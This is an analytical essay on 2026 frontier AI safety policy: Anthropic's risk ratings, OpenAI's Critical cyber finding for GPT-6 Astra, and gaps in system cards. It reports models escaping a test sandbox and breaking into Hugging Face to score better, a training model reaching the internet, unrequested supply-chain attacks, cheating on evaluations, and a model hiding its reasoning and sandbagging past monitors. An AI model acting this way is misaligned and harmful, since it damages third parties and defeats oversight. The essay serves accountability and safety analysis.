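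Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating for Opus 5.5 from "very low" to "low". Zvi quotes Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", so the estimated risk had already risen without a change of label. Version 3.4 does not assign a probability to either label, and moving from one to the other does not trigger any new safeguard.

### Holding a developer to an estimate

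An argued estimate is harder to enforce than a threshold with fixed duties. When Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Opus 4, its policy required particular safeguards, and outsiders could see whether the new filters were running. The policy in force when it struggled to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5 required it to explain its reasoning. Critics can call that reasoning weak, but weak reasoning does not breach the policy unless Anthropic has left out something it promised to include.

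The comparison makes the old system look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and its February decision on AI R&D-4 shows how much that judgment could depend on a few conversations with staff. The company could also change its own duties, as it did when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4.

Fixed duties can also discourage candour. Anthropic might have been less willing to write that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if that statement had obliged it to halt the release. The new system makes it easier for the company to be candid, which is good for readers, but it also means that the admission has no consequences for the company.

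The new policy creates some duties that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish reports on schedule, keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, disclose important departures from the practices it describes, and acknowledge redactions. These duties cover Anthropic's conduct better than its conclusions. Its February report analyzes risks in detail but takes less than a page to move from that analysis to its overall conclusions. The table of contents lists the overall risk assessment, the weighing of risks against benefits, the next section, and the appendices as all starting on page 91.

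Anthropic could tie its estimates to action without returning to the old safety levels. It could state what range of probability "low" covers, and keep a threshold's wording fixed once it has begun testing a model against that threshold. It could also require an outside review when a rating is higher, much as it already requires the board and the Trust to approve arguments based on rivals' risks. The Trust can already request a review of the next Risk Report that covers Opus 5.5, without waiting for a new version of the policy.

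## GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had dropped its general promise not to train or release models whose risks it could not contain. OpenAI still had a similar promise on paper, to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards for that level. In July, critics argued that one of OpenAI's models had already reached Critical in cybersecurity without the company declaring it. In September, OpenAI declared that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level, and released it two days later.

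### The dispute over the Hugging Face models

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on July 21. Four days later, Nolan (2026) reported arguments for classifying the unreleased model as Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going any further. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. The models had worked on their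 own over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face, and combined several unknown flaws.

The strength of this argument depends on whether one applies the half of the Critical definition about exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems or the half about a novel attack planned from a high-level goal. The breach is weak evidence for the first half, which requires exploits for "many" systems. Johnson also pointed out that the exploits must cover "all severity levels", and that the flaws in this case may not have included the most serious kind, which gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

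The breach is much better evidence that the models could plan an attack. They were trying to pass a test, and they came up with an attack on another company without anyone suggesting it. OpenAI's spokesperson did not address the question about Critical, but told Nolan that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI could have replied that Hugging Face was not a hardened target or that the methods were not new.

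On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical, but it did not give a level for the unreleased model. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implied only that it had never given the unreleased model that label.

OpenAI's view of that model before the breach is not much help either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach does not prove that the model had reached Critical, because one successful attack does not show that it could repeat the attack reliably. But OpenAI could hardly have ruled Critical out, and two weeks after Nolan's article it was imposing strict controls on Astra because it could not rule Critical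 out for that model.

Johnson also revived his group's February complaint about misalignment safeguards, since OpenAI could no longer say that its models lacked long-range autonomy. In September, OpenAI accepted that its framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra, "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". That wording is still consistent with OpenAI's February position that High cyber capability alone was not enough to require these safeguards.

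### From "cannot rule out" to release

The sequence from the first announcement about Astra to its release took 27 days.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
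| August 28 | Restarted the large run under new requirements, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI disclosed its doubts quickly. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion the company had reached the night before. Although the framework did not require it to, OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

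The August 7 announcement was a precautionary designation in most respects, but OpenAI did not call it one. In February, the company had said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and listed new controls, including isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights, and monitors on every use of Astra as an agent. It did not say it was treating Astra as Critical. If it had, people would naturally have asked why it had not halted development.

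OpenAI had paused only part of the work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for the new security controls on August 18, while others already met the requirements. Earlier that month, a member of the company's technical staff had told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". That description is fair, since the work slowed but did not halt.

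The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for good results, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. In its September account, OpenAI describes the pause as a response to the Hugging Face breach and says it used the time to secure its training systems. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both the breach and the doubts about Astra seem to have contributed to the wider slowdown, but the pause itself was probably not the halt that the framework demanded, and would probably have happened even if Astra had been well below Critical.

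Fortune reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined that Astra was a Critical risk. In its own post that day, OpenAI still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The distinction matters for compliance because the framework requires OpenAI to halt when a model reaches Critical but has no equivalent instruction for a model that may have reached it.

### The evidence that settled the level

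The September 1 finding was based on automated tests and work by security experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. This score is not very informative, because descriptions of the flaws may have been in the training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

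On the newer flaws, Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack. This result was more important because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, while ExploitBench starts from known ones.

The expert assessments tested the threshold more directly. In a hardened browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into a complete attack that could take control of the computer outside the browser's protections when a file was opened. In a hardened operating system, it found several flaws that together gave an ordinary user account full control. Johnson had suggested in July that a model might have to demonstrate this sort of deep access to count as Critical, and OpenAI had evidence that Astra could gain it.

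Even so, the published evidence does not quite match the definition. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many hardened real-world critical systems". The definition also requires a model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI claims only, in its announcement, that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI does not explain how much the experts contributed during their assessments, or describe a test of the other way to reach Critical, in which a model devises a new attack from a general goal.

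These gaps matter less because OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the threshold despite them. If that was a mistake, it was safer than wrongly placing Astra below the threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* links to a report that Astra solved the British government's hardest cyber test in five hours, which also suggests that the finding was right.

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results add to the evidence for this generation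 of models, although they cover two products and come from people working with the model.

### What the duty to halt required

Besides the duty to halt, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while a Critical model is in development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

OpenAI's announcement dealt only with whether the safeguards were good enough, and said they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The announcement did not say that the company had specified a Critical standard, or that the duty to halt had applied and then ended.

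OpenAI arguably fulfilled the purpose of the duty. According to Fortune, a halt is meant to give the company time to work out better protections, and OpenAI used its pauses to do that. A complete halt would also have stopped useful work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the secured environments first, and some of Astra's safeguards, such as its greater tendency to refuse harmful requests, come from training. If "development" includes that training, a complete halt would have made the model harder to fix.

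This argument applies much better to safety work and small experiments than to the large training run. That run was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI presumably expected to be more capable. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. If OpenAI had already reached that conclusion, it needed a Critical standard before restarting. If it reached the conclusion later, it had to have a standard or stop the run from that point, which was September 1 at the latest.

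OpenAI could reply that it had a Critical standard. It restarted the run only after putting "new safety and security requirements" in place, and these may have amounted to such a standard without being called one. The framework uses the word "specified", which does not clearly mean published, so an internal document might be enough.

That would satisfy the letter of the duty, but outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI has described many of its controls, such as encryption of the weights and monitoring of every Astra workload that uses tools. A standard would also have to specify how well the controls must work. For example, it might set the share of dangerous actions a monitor must catch, or how long a training environment must contain an expert attacker who is trying to break out. OpenAI has published some targets for its response times, but nothing it calls a Critical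 standard.

The company's reasoning in September had more in common with its original 2023 rules. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reports that OpenAI planned to score each risk before and after adding safeguards. It would stop development if it could not bring the risk below critical, and would release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower. Under these rules, strong enough safeguards could justify continuing work on a very capable model. In 2025, OpenAI replaced the second score with a promise to specify a standard first, which is harder to satisfy by asserting that safeguards work.

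The 2025 paper *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out" how to respond to Critical capabilities. Delaying the details was reasonable while no model was close to that level, because OpenAI would know more about the danger later. But it meant that OpenAI would have to write the rules when a valuable model depended on them, which is when a company has the strongest reason to make them lenient.

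### The missing revision

Version 2 of the framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI does not appear to have done so before releasing Astra, or by early December 2026.

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as already in progress, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI's announcement of the Critical finding two weeks later still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework.

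No new version followed soon after the release either. On September 28, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists several posts from October 7 to November 9, including an updated set of rules for model behaviour and a new system for stopping AI workloads, but no revised framework. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in November, it therefore seems to have still not published the safeguards required at that level.

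OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, has a similar name but does not fill the gap. It explains how OpenAI's practices match new laws in California and the European Union, and describes the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI may have had good reasons not to rush a rewrite of version 2, but it could have published a short interim standard for Astra. The breach had shown that a model could do harm during a test, while most of the detailed safeguards in version 2 concern release. Rewriting the document in three weeks could have produced a poor standard that OpenAI would soon have to replace. For the interim standard, OpenAI could have published the security requirements it had already written for its own teams, with any sensitive details removed.

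### OpenAI's case for its safeguards

OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient depends on how well they protect against both misuse by people and unauthorised action by Astra itself. OpenAI has stronger evidence on misuse.

OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from most users. It planned to give them first to a small group of testers, then to defenders in a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, Astra would refuse such work, and classifiers would check requests and answers. Accounts that looked risky would face stricter refusals. OpenAI accepted that these restrictions would get in the way of legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company warned that its checks could interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

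The main figure in OpenAI's case is Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for disallowed requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop by a factor of almost five.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says this makes low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol unsurprising. If the 59% comes from that set, some of the improvement is due to the prompts having targeted earlier models. OpenAI tried to keep Astra from merely learning the test by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

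If attempts were independent, a refusal rate of 91.5% would give an attacker better than even odds of succeeding within eight tries, compared with two against GPT-5.6 Sol. This overstates how easily an attacker could get past the whole system, because real attempts are not independent and these tests left out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production. OpenAI also ran a harder test in which an attacker could adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models on that test too.

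OpenAI's results on unauthorised action look almost perfect. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action the model attempted, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

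Zero failures in tests like these should be read cautiously, because OpenAI built the first test around a failure it already knew about, and developers are most likely to have fixed failures of that kind. In a broader simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra still received flags for serious misbehaviour, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

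OpenAI also argued that the safeguards on its released models in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This may be true, but those safeguards were off because OpenAI was running a test. The claim is reassuring about customers' use of Astra but much less relevant to the risk inside OpenAI, where testers sometimes have to turn protections off to measure what a model can do.

### What the British tests found

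The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs.

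OpenAI found that Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while the institute found that Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often. Some of this apparent conflict may come from what they counted. In its test with tempting targets, OpenAI counted attempts, whereas the institute counted completed attacks. A more capable model will succeed more often even if it tries no more often. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 40% of runs and usually failed, Astra could attempt it less often and still complete it more often.

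That explanation would support OpenAI's claim about alignment but not its claim about safety, because the targets of an attack care how often it succeeds. The explanation also assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol failed often, which may not be true. The simpler explanation is that Astra behaves well in situations like those OpenAI tested and less well in others, which would fit the warning OpenAI added to its card.

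The 91.5% figure measures whether Astra refuses harmful requests, while the British institute measured what Astra does when it has received no such request, so the British result does not refute the figure. The release version may also have behaved better, and in production the classifiers and monitors might have stopped the attack. But with the classifiers off, training alone failed to keep Astra within its task in more than a quarter of the runs, which shows how much OpenAI depends on those safeguards.

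Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In OpenAI's experiments, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage, though OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI has since proposed common rules for developers, and the first threshold in those rules would put monitorability ahead of other concerns, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

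There is some evidence that tests can make a model look worse than it is. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. The British figure could therefore overstate what Astra would do in practice, but it could also understate it, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

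OpenAI had a reasonable case that restricted access and several layers of filtering would keep most attackers from using Astra's best cyber abilities. Its case on unauthorised action was weaker, because the outside test conflicted with OpenAI's own results and the monitors meant to catch remaining failures had become easier to evade. A published Critical standard would have made clear whether a result like 29.2% without classifiers was acceptable or should have blocked the release.

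### GPT-6.1 Astra and the longer halt

OpenAI's most complete stop came after Astra's release. On September 20, a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. The company had spent August isolating its training systems, and the incident happened in the kind of environment those measures were supposed to secure.

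This halt came closer to what the framework had described than anything OpenAI did when it found Astra to be Critical. OpenAI later pointed out that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which makes it stronger evidence that the company will sometimes stop. But OpenAI halted in response to a containment failure, not a capability finding, and the duty to halt at Critical was supposed to work before anything went wrong.

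OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented staying within scope as one of the original Astra's main improvements. The company went ahead with other GPT-6.1 models. By November, its website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models, and it had published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra.

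The new model's behavior led to this decision, and its capability level had little to do with it. A successor to Astra would very likely have been Critical in cybersecurity, but OpenAI had already released Astra, which was also Critical. Another finding of Critical adds little information, and OpenAI has no higher level that would trigger more safeguards.

### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI has since put more weight on reviews that every frontier model must pass, whatever its level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases like those used in other dangerous industries, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

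In November, OpenAI described its safeguards from training to release. During research, it relies mainly on containment. Training environments have no live internet access and are separated from other systems by several layers of isolation, because the Hugging Face breach had shown that one sandbox was not enough. Containment gets harder once staff begin using a model, since they may connect it to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring for data theft or attempts to get around restrictions. Before a public release, it also has to address misuse by large numbers of outside users.

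A review at each stage could make precautionary designations less important, because developers would have to show that a model is safe before each step, whatever level it has reached. This would have helped with the unreleased model in July. OpenAI had underestimated that model's abilities, but a requirement to monitor every model in such tests would have applied regardless of its estimate.

However, the reviews are only as demanding as the standard they apply. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By mid-November it was describing outside assessors' work as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), which suggests that it had begun to write some. But it had not published a rule for how strong a case must be before training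 may continue.

OpenAI has made more measurable progress on stopping a model once it detects a problem. In August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. Control Room, a system announced in November, can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. But a person or monitor must first detect a problem and issue that command, and detection may take much longer than 35 seconds if the model can hide its reasoning.

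## What system cards let outsiders check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) covers a family of three models. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and ruled out Critical, mainly because of tests on the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests used OpenAI's own software and a great deal of computing power, so almost nobody outside the company could repeat them. Readers could only judge whether the evidence in the card supported the conclusion.

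### What a reader needs

To test a developer's finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold, a reader needs eight things:

1. The threshold, in the words the developer applied.
2. The test, and the score that the developer fixed beforehand as a sign of danger. A developer that picks the score afterwards can pick one that the model happens to miss.
3. The version of the model tested, since developers often test an unfinished one.
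4. The elicitation, including the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts and whether the model could refuse.
5. The result and its uncertainty.
6. The decision rule, meaning what results lead to what conclusion and how sure the developer must be.
7. The safeguards, and how well they worked when tested.
8. The remaining risk, including the risk that the finding is wrong.

Small details in this list can change a result a lot. On one biology test with an indicative threshold of 80%, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% if OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 83.8% if it counted them as right.

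*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes most of the first six items. The last two matter because a developer releases a model together with its safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four developers. The stronger ones let an outsider reconstruct the whole path from a measured ability to a threshold, a safeguard, a remaining risk and a decision. The comparison is one researcher's unscored, self-published reading, but whether an outsider can reconstruct that path is a sensible test of a card.

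### GPT-5.6 Sol against the list

The table applies the list to OpenAI's finding that Sol was High and not Critical in cybersecurity.

| Item | Mark | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Given | Both halves of the Critical definition |
| Test and pre-set score | Partial | A description of the main test, VulnLMP, without a pre-set score |
| Version tested | Partial | The model's name, without the exact version used in VulnLMP |
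| Elicitation | Partial | Runs of several days with tools and heavy computing, but no budget and no word on refusals |
| Result and uncertainty | Partial | No working exploit of critical severity, but no number of runs or targets |
| Decision rule | Absent | No statement of how much evidence it takes to rule Critical out |
| Safeguards | Given | Each layer of protection, with test figures for several |
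| Remaining risk | Partial | Known weaknesses, without an estimate |

In VulnLMP, a model searches widely used, hardened software for unknown flaws and tries to turn them into attacks. It can follow many leads at once, and a separate verifier has to confirm that a crash is a real security problem. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* names two of the targets, Chromium and Firefox. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of exploits, but never built a complete one. According to OpenAI, the model was bad at judging which leads deserved more work.

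A result of zero successes is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. If OpenAI made 10 independent runs, Sol's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, compared with about 3% if it made 100. OpenAI also restricted its claim to software "in standard configurations" and did not report what happened in other configurations.

It's also unclear how much help Sol had. OpenAI describes the research campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time". If people supervised them, Sol failed even with human help, which strengthens the rule-out because a Critical model has to succeed without human intervention. If another AI system supervised them, the supervision was just part of the elicitation.

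Results from outside testers included more numbers. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, and Sol solved 19. It solved none of the nine hardest, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28% on challenges that hard. One of its successes involved a flaw that lets a malicious phone app read other apps' private data. Sol could therefore already do some of what the first half of the Critical definition describes, and whether it meets that half depends on how OpenAI interprets "many", "hardened" and "all severity levels".

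VulnLMP does not cover the second half of the definition, which concerns novel attacks planned from a general goal. OpenAI lists no test of its own with a Critical threshold for this. The closest evidence comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol did not complete an attack on a second network with more protections, and the institute warned that both networks were simpler than real ones. The card therefore gave the least evidence about the ability that critics pointed to after the Hugging Face breach later that month.

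OpenAI gave outsiders more to check in the same card's biology section, which included a numerical indicative threshold for each of its seven tests. The best-scoring models exceeded three of the four thresholds for High and none of the three for Critical, and readers can see how far the scores were from the thresholds. For example, Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600 on predicting which altered virus shells would package successfully. OpenAI also said that further studies in real laboratories might change the High label, but it didn't say what those studies would have to find.

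Open-ended research on software flaws is harder to score than a set of questions. Still, OpenAI could have reported how many projects Sol attacked, how often, and how many working exploits would have counted as Critical.

The version matters because the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" soon covered two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes a new Sol for ChatGPT users, while some other products kept the July one. OpenAI tells them apart by month and assessed the August version separately. It inferred that the two smaller July models, Terra and Luna, were below Critical because Sol was more capable and had not reached that level. That inference is reasonable, but any mistake about Sol carries over to Terra and Luna.

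The safeguards are the best-documented part of the card. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of a deliberately hard set of cyber examples and 94.8% of a similar set for biology. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find more like them. OpenAI still concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it did not estimate how much risk remained.

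Sol was probably below Critical on the first half of the definition, since it failed to complete an exploit in OpenAI's test and solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. But readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of how thorough the search was, and the card contains much less evidence about the second half.

### What studies of disclosure have found

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies when writing the STREAM standard. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could still score well.

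In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one o3 test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's reporting met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so the typical report was probably worse.

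Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, so the developers could have improved a lot by copying each other. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. A year later, OpenAI still did not state in its GPT-5.6 system card what would have overturned its finding on the Critical threshold.

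Two of the gaps changed how the results looked:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest. The human virology scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is rough.
- **o3:** OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later asked the models to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement.

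OpenAI has since fixed the second problem. The GPT-5.6 card uses SecureBio's preferred format and explains how OpenAI derived its 31% threshold from the scores of 36 experts.

Reed and colleagues left out uplift trials and adversarial testing, which STREAM does not yet cover. The omission is significant for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic's decision relied heavily on its weapon-planning trial.

Surveys that cover more companies go into less depth. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard to compare documents or notice what is missing. They also built an automated scoring system and ran it on 50 models for less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below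 60%.

An automated score of this kind rewards a developer for covering a topic, which is easier than providing good evidence on it. In the same month, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI a D for risk assessment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates how firmly companies commit to sharing test results, but a high score doesn't guarantee good system cards. Anthropic scored 77%, and OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43%, partly because it hadn't committed to publishing results. It does publish them, but its framework would allow it to publish less.

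The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators with the help of seven outside experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, though Anthropic and OpenAI had received a B in the previous edition. The reviewers criticised all nine companies for running no uplift trials on the flagship models in the index, and found that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

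The lower grades may not mean that the companies' testing got worse. Each reviewer decides how to weigh the indicators, the panel had a new member, and a better test in one year can make the next year's look inadequate. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades do not reflect the GPT-5.6 card. It also can't verify the companies' reports, so it has to assume they are truthful.

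### The developer chooses the tests

A developer that met every STREAM criterion would still decide which tests to run and which to report. A reader can notice a number missing from a card, but not a test with worrying results that the developer left out altogether. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

Developers also change their tests, often for good reasons. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a new set of 63 hacking puzzles, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7%, so OpenAI will presumably need another set soon. OpenAI also replaced some of its tests for AI self-improvement because they had become too easy or contained problems that no model could solve. These changes make the tests more informative about new models, but readers can no longer compare new results with old ones to see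 how quickly models are approaching a threshold.

The developer usually summarises the work of outside testers too. METR found that Sol cheated unusually often on METR's software tasks, so it did not consider its estimate of the model's abilities robust. In its summary, OpenAI added that the behaviour may reflect "improved instruction following" and training for persistence. This more favourable explanation may be right. OpenAI labelled the text as its own summary and linked to METR's full report, so readers can compare the two. Readers have only the developer's version when testers publish nothing themselves.

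Time is another constraint, because developers write cards on commercial schedules and several teams may be finishing tests as the launch approaches. STREAM therefore asks how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. For GPT-5.6, four private firms began testing the safeguards on June 3, about five weeks before the card came out. OpenAI used the time to fix the problems the firms found.

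### Late and missing cards

In 2025, some cards came out well after their models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short card in April. The more detailed report that Reed and colleagues assessed followed on June 27. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. In the meantime, customers could use both models, but outsiders had little or no way to check the companies' safety claims.

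Since then, the leading developers have more often published a card at launch. Google did so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. Some developers are now legally required to publish. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6 by releasing a preview card during the first, limited stage of the launch, which gave outsiders a chance to object before the models became widely available.

System cards are still sometimes late, as with Gemini 4 Argon, though that delay mattered less because access was restricted at first. Even a card published on launch day comes too late for outsiders to influence the decision. They can only persuade the developer to change its safeguards afterwards, or to withdraw a model that customers already depend on.

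### Models that never get a card

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that only staff use may never have one. Outsiders learned about the unreleased model's capabilities from the harm it caused in the July breach.

This gap matters because some of the main dangers do not depend on release. A thief can steal the weights of an internal model, and the model can sabotage research or break out of a test. A company's most capable model is also often one it has not yet released.

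Even a model that later gets a system card has usually been in internal use for a while. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. OpenAI deserves some credit for the disclosure, since readers don't know whether the other companies do any better.

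A system card can contain useful information about internal use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 included a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulations of OpenAI staff working with AI models. But readers got the forecast only at release, after the period it was most relevant to had begun.

Anthropic's Risk Reports partly close the gap by covering some internal models. A company can also publish a short notice as soon as it has serious doubts about a model, before finishing the system card, as OpenAI did for Astra in August.

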